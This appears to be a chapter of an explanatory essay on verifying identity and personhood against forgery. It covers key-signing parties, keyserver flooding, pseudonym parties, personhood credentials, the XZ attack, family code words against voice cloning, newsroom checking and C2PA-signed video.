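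### An ID card from a country that doesn't exist

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, has long held key-signing parties at its conferences. Debian developer Gunnar Wolf describes one from 2005 in *What defines an identity?* (2014). More than 200 people stood face to face in a ring and passed each other their passports for about two hours, with roughly 36 seconds for each encounter. Wolf writes that by the end nobody was checking anything, and they all relied on somebody else to raise the alarm.

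At the following year's conference, in Mexico, Martin Krafft showed many of the participants an ID card from the "Transnational Republic," which is not a country. Krafft (2006) reported that only about 10% noticed and asked about it, and that two earlier tests had similar results. But the card carried his real name, and many people there already knew him, so he wasn't testing whether a stranger could steal an identity.

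Some of the other 90% weren't fooled either. One participant had quietly marked the keys he wouldn't sign, and Moritz (2006), in *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys*, admitted doing the same when people showed odd documents, such as a university cafeteria card. Krafft didn't report how many signatures he eventually received.

But an impostor would need to fool only a few people. Krafft showed the card to as many as 120 people. If just one in ten had signed for a stranger with such a card, the stranger would have collected up to 12 signatures, and GnuPG's rule requires three at most. An impostor gets many attempts at a large party, and tired people looking at the same document tend to make the same mistake.

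Debian later encouraged people to talk to each other instead of processing everyone in a line. Wolf now signs keys only for people he knows, including those he knows only by a pseudonym. The tradition has survived, and *Get your personalized map of DebConf25 in Brest* (2025) offered maps to participants in a conference-long signing party to help them decide whom to approach.

### Fifty-five thousand unwanted signatures

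Few people outside such projects took up key signing. The computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, calls actual use of the web of trust rare "even among privacy activists," though he gives no figures. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from a branch of the Linux Foundation, gives two reasons: signing by hand takes too much work for most projects, and the web is useful only if everyone can see who has signed for whom, which exposes relationships that people may want to keep private.

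In 2019 an attacker exploited key servers, the public directories where people looked up keys. The servers let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a developer, found about 55,000 bogus signatures on his, as he recounts in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*. Another victim's key had nearly 150,000, according to Decipher's *OpenPGP certificate attack worries experts*. GnuPG could usually no longer import Gillmor's key from the servers. On a computer that already had it, checking one piece of signed software took 145 seconds of processing instead of less than one.

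The junk made the genuine signatures impractical to use, even though the attacker hadn't forged anyone's identity or broken any encryption. Neal (2019) explained that the operators couldn't prevent such attacks without redesigning the servers, and anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) told people to stop using those servers. Gillmor recommended a newer server that resists flooding because it doesn't distribute other people's signatures. It is a good place to get an updated key, but it leaves out the record of who had vouched for whom.

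### One body, one token

Even a perfect web of trust couldn't reveal that one person was behind many fake accounts. A man can go to one key-signing party as Charlie and another as Dave, and people at both will sign in good faith. Ford points out that acquaintances can vouch for what they have seen, such as a colleague's skill at the piano, but not that she has no other name. He adds that people often have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate.

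His alternative is the pseudonym party, which counts people without identifying them. Everyone who wants a token gathers in an enclosed area before a deadline, when organizers close the entrances. As people leave one at a time, an organizer scans one anonymous digital code for each. The organizers then publish the list of codes, and anyone who was there can compare its length with the size of the crowd. Each code works as a token until the next party, perhaps a month or a year later. A website could count likes or votes only from accounts with a valid token, so an operator with one token and a thousand AI personas would be counted only once.

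Parties in different towns need the same deadline so that nobody can attend two. The organizers in one town could still fake a whole event with AI-generated video and award themselves thousands of tokens. To deter this, Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from other towns to watch. Even if these witnesses visited only one event in ten, organizers who faked a party every month would have a 72% chance of being visited within a year. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review from the same year, suggested that online parties might work as long as people could recognize deepfakes, but it is no longer safe to assume that they can.

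Someone could also pay people to attend and hand over their tokens. Ford proposes a private booth that prints each person one real token and several fakes. Only that person knows which is real, so a buyer has little reason to pay for any of them. The booth's design was unfinished when he described it. The parties would also exclude prisoners, many people who can't travel, and anyone at work when the doors close. If towns around the world shared one deadline, it would fall in the middle of the night for some.

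### Credentials that prove only personhood

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way for people to prove they are real without attending a gathering every month. A government or another trusted organization would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have its credential, then issue one to her phone. When she joins an online forum, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a pseudonym that stays the same if she tries to join again, so it can refuse her a second account. Each site receives a different pseudonym, so sites can't link her accounts even if they and the issuer share records.

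The scheme assumes that AI can't pass for a person offline and can't break the cryptography. Not every issuer has to meet applicants in person, but some offline check has to support the credential.

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on government ID would initially leave many of them out. Others might also dismiss what people without credentials post. A hostile government could exploit this by refusing credentials to dissidents, and a corrupt issuer could create extra ones for itself.

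People can also sell or rent a credential. If renting one cost $20 a month, ten thousand verified accounts would cost a forger $200,000 a month, which would stop most pranksters but not a government. Periodic checks that the original holder still has the credential would make renting harder. If a site doesn't limit how many accounts each credential can verify, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms," where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. Each issuer limits a person to one credential, so one person might have five accounts on a site that accepts five issuers.

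### Where the schemes stand in 2026

The Linux kernel project still relies on people signing each other's keys, and each developer needs signatures from two others. The Linux Foundation began looking for a replacement after what it calls a fictitious developer, probably working for a government, spent two years gaining control of a widely used program called XZ and nearly spread malware through it.

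Under the new design, people who know each other would exchange signed "relationship credentials" by phone, and communities could issue personhood credentials to their members. In February 2026, 200 people at a one-day event tried an app for this and made more than 650 connections, according to LF Decentralized Trust. That is about six or seven each, a much more realistic number of people to get to know than the 200 in Debian's ring. But the app exchanged credentials instantly, so a connection might reflect a long conversation or a few seconds in a queue.

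ASML (2026), a Harvard lab, reports that project members showed the tools to kernel maintainers that same week. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the abstract for an October talk, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) called the technology ready for the kernel to adopt but described PGP as the system in use. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is more centralized and identifies unique people with a biometric scanner called the Orb. Adler and colleagues note that some governments have restricted it over its data collection.

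None of these credentials would necessarily have stopped the XZ attack. The attacker used a false name, but presumably at least one real person was behind it, and that person could have obtained a personhood credential. Requiring the attacker to meet two developers in person would have been a greater obstacle, though an intelligence agency could send an officer to a conference. Even after such a meeting, the developers would still have had to read the attacker's code to check that it was safe.

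### A word agreed at the kitchen table

Families can protect later phone calls by agreeing on a code word in person, which requires no special software. Suppose a mother and daughter choose a word at home. Months later, someone with the daughter's voice calls to say she has crashed the car and needs money. The mother can ask for the word. A forger can clone the daughter's voice from recordings, but those recordings won't contain the word if the family has never used it online.

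Suppose half of such calls are fake, the real daughter would remember the word 90% of the time, and an impostor would guess it 1% of the time. A caller who gives the right word then has a 99% chance of being the daughter. If she doesn't give it, the chance is still about 9%, because the daughter might forget the word after an accident. The mother should then hang up and call the number she already has. A forger can make a false number appear on her screen, but usually can't answer when she dials the real one.

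These methods fail if the forger has stolen the daughter's phone or tricked another relative into revealing the word. They also can't show whether she is speaking freely, which Krasin's wife needed to know when he called from KGB custody. A company can use the same methods to protect large payments. The Hong Kong employee who transferred money after a fabricated video meeting might have discovered the fraud by calling one of his colleagues on a number he already had.

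### What it costs a newsroom to check

Reporters often have to question people they have never met, so they have no code word or trusted phone number to use. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holding the Line*, a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that checking is likely to take longer as fakes become easier to make. A reporter could once test a claim against a website, a public record or a voice on the phone. Forgers can now fabricate any of these, so she has to check them too. Anyone can also dismiss her finished story as AI-made with almost no effort.

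The argument is convincing, but the researchers drew it from a one-day workshop of journalists, technologists and other specialists and didn't measure the hours or money involved. Participants said they often couldn't reliably tell whether they were talking to a human on a Zoom or phone call. They also found detection software hard to use, because an editor who sees a 70% confidence rating that a picture is genuine still doesn't know whether to print it.

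Going to the scene avoids several of these problems. A reporter there can see what lies outside the frame of a video, choose her own witnesses instead of relying on people who contacted her, and question them separately. But a visit takes hours, and most newsrooms can't send someone to check every clip. A visit also isn't conclusive if somebody else controls what she sees, as Shulgin discovered after his tour of Russia.

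### What a signed video proves

A camera can sign a video much as Charlie signs a message. The leading standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose supporters include Adobe, OpenAI and several news organizations. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then signs a record, called a manifest, that contains the hash and details of how it made the file. Editing software adds its changes to the record. A recipient can later recompute the hash and check the signatures.

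A valid signature is strong evidence that nobody has secretly changed the file since the camera signed it. It doesn't prove that the event was real, because someone could have staged the scene or filmed a screen showing a fake. The camera's clock or location could also be wrong. C2PA's record covers how a file was made, and Trust over IP's *How Can We Trust What We See Online?* (2025) describes a companion standard for identifying who made it. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of missile debris at a school. Even if the photograph is genuine, an expert still has to determine whose missile it was.

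Readers can rarely make even the basic check. One news organization told Schellmann and colleagues that its photo-import software had been removing the manifests. The supplier fixed that, but the organization's publishing system still removes them before readers see the pictures. Social media platforms regularly remove such data too. Poynter (2026) notes that only a limited number of camera models support the standard, although a free phone app called ProofMode lets journalists try it. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is fake.

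### A witness, a reporter and a reader in Toronto

Suppose part of Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge really does fall one night. A retired railwayman films it from the riverbank with a C2PA camera and sends the file to a local reporter who has known him for ten years. She calls him on his usual number and asks whether he was there or saw it on a screen. Then she drives to the river, compares the damage with the video, and talks to another witness. Her newspaper publishes the original file with its manifest and explains how she knows the man and what she saw herself.

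A reader in Toronto can check that the file hasn't changed since the camera signed it, but she still has to trust several people and systems because she can't confirm the friendship or visit the river herself.

| What the reader wants to know | What supports it | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the video? | The signature and hash | The camera maker's protection of its keys, and the checking software |
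| Did the camera film a real bridge? | The railwayman's account and the reporter's visit | Their honesty and eyesight |
| Did it happen that night? | The recorded time and the second witness | The camera's clock, the witness and the reporter |
| Is the railwayman who he seems to be? | Ten years of acquaintance | The reporter |
| Did the newspaper publish this? | Its usual web address | The newspaper and the security of its website |

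The visit matters because it gives the reader evidence that doesn't depend on the railwayman. Suppose the video is misleading if he staged it, if someone stole the camera's key, or if the recorded time and place are wrong. The reporter's account is misleading if she is dishonest or misunderstands what she learns. Suppose also that each of these five problems has an independent 5% chance of occurring. If she only telephones him, his dishonesty would make both the video and her account misleading, and there is a 5.9% chance that both mislead the reader. If she sees the damage herself, that chance falls to 1.4%.

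This works best when the witness can safely reveal who and where he is. Schellmann and colleagues warn that a manifest can reveal the location of an anonymous source, and that an authoritarian government could use it to track reporters. If the railwayman lived under such a government, the newspaper might have to remove the manifest and withhold his name. The reader in Toronto would then have to trust the newspaper alone, much as readers of the *Chronicle of Current Events* had to trust editors they couldn't identify.
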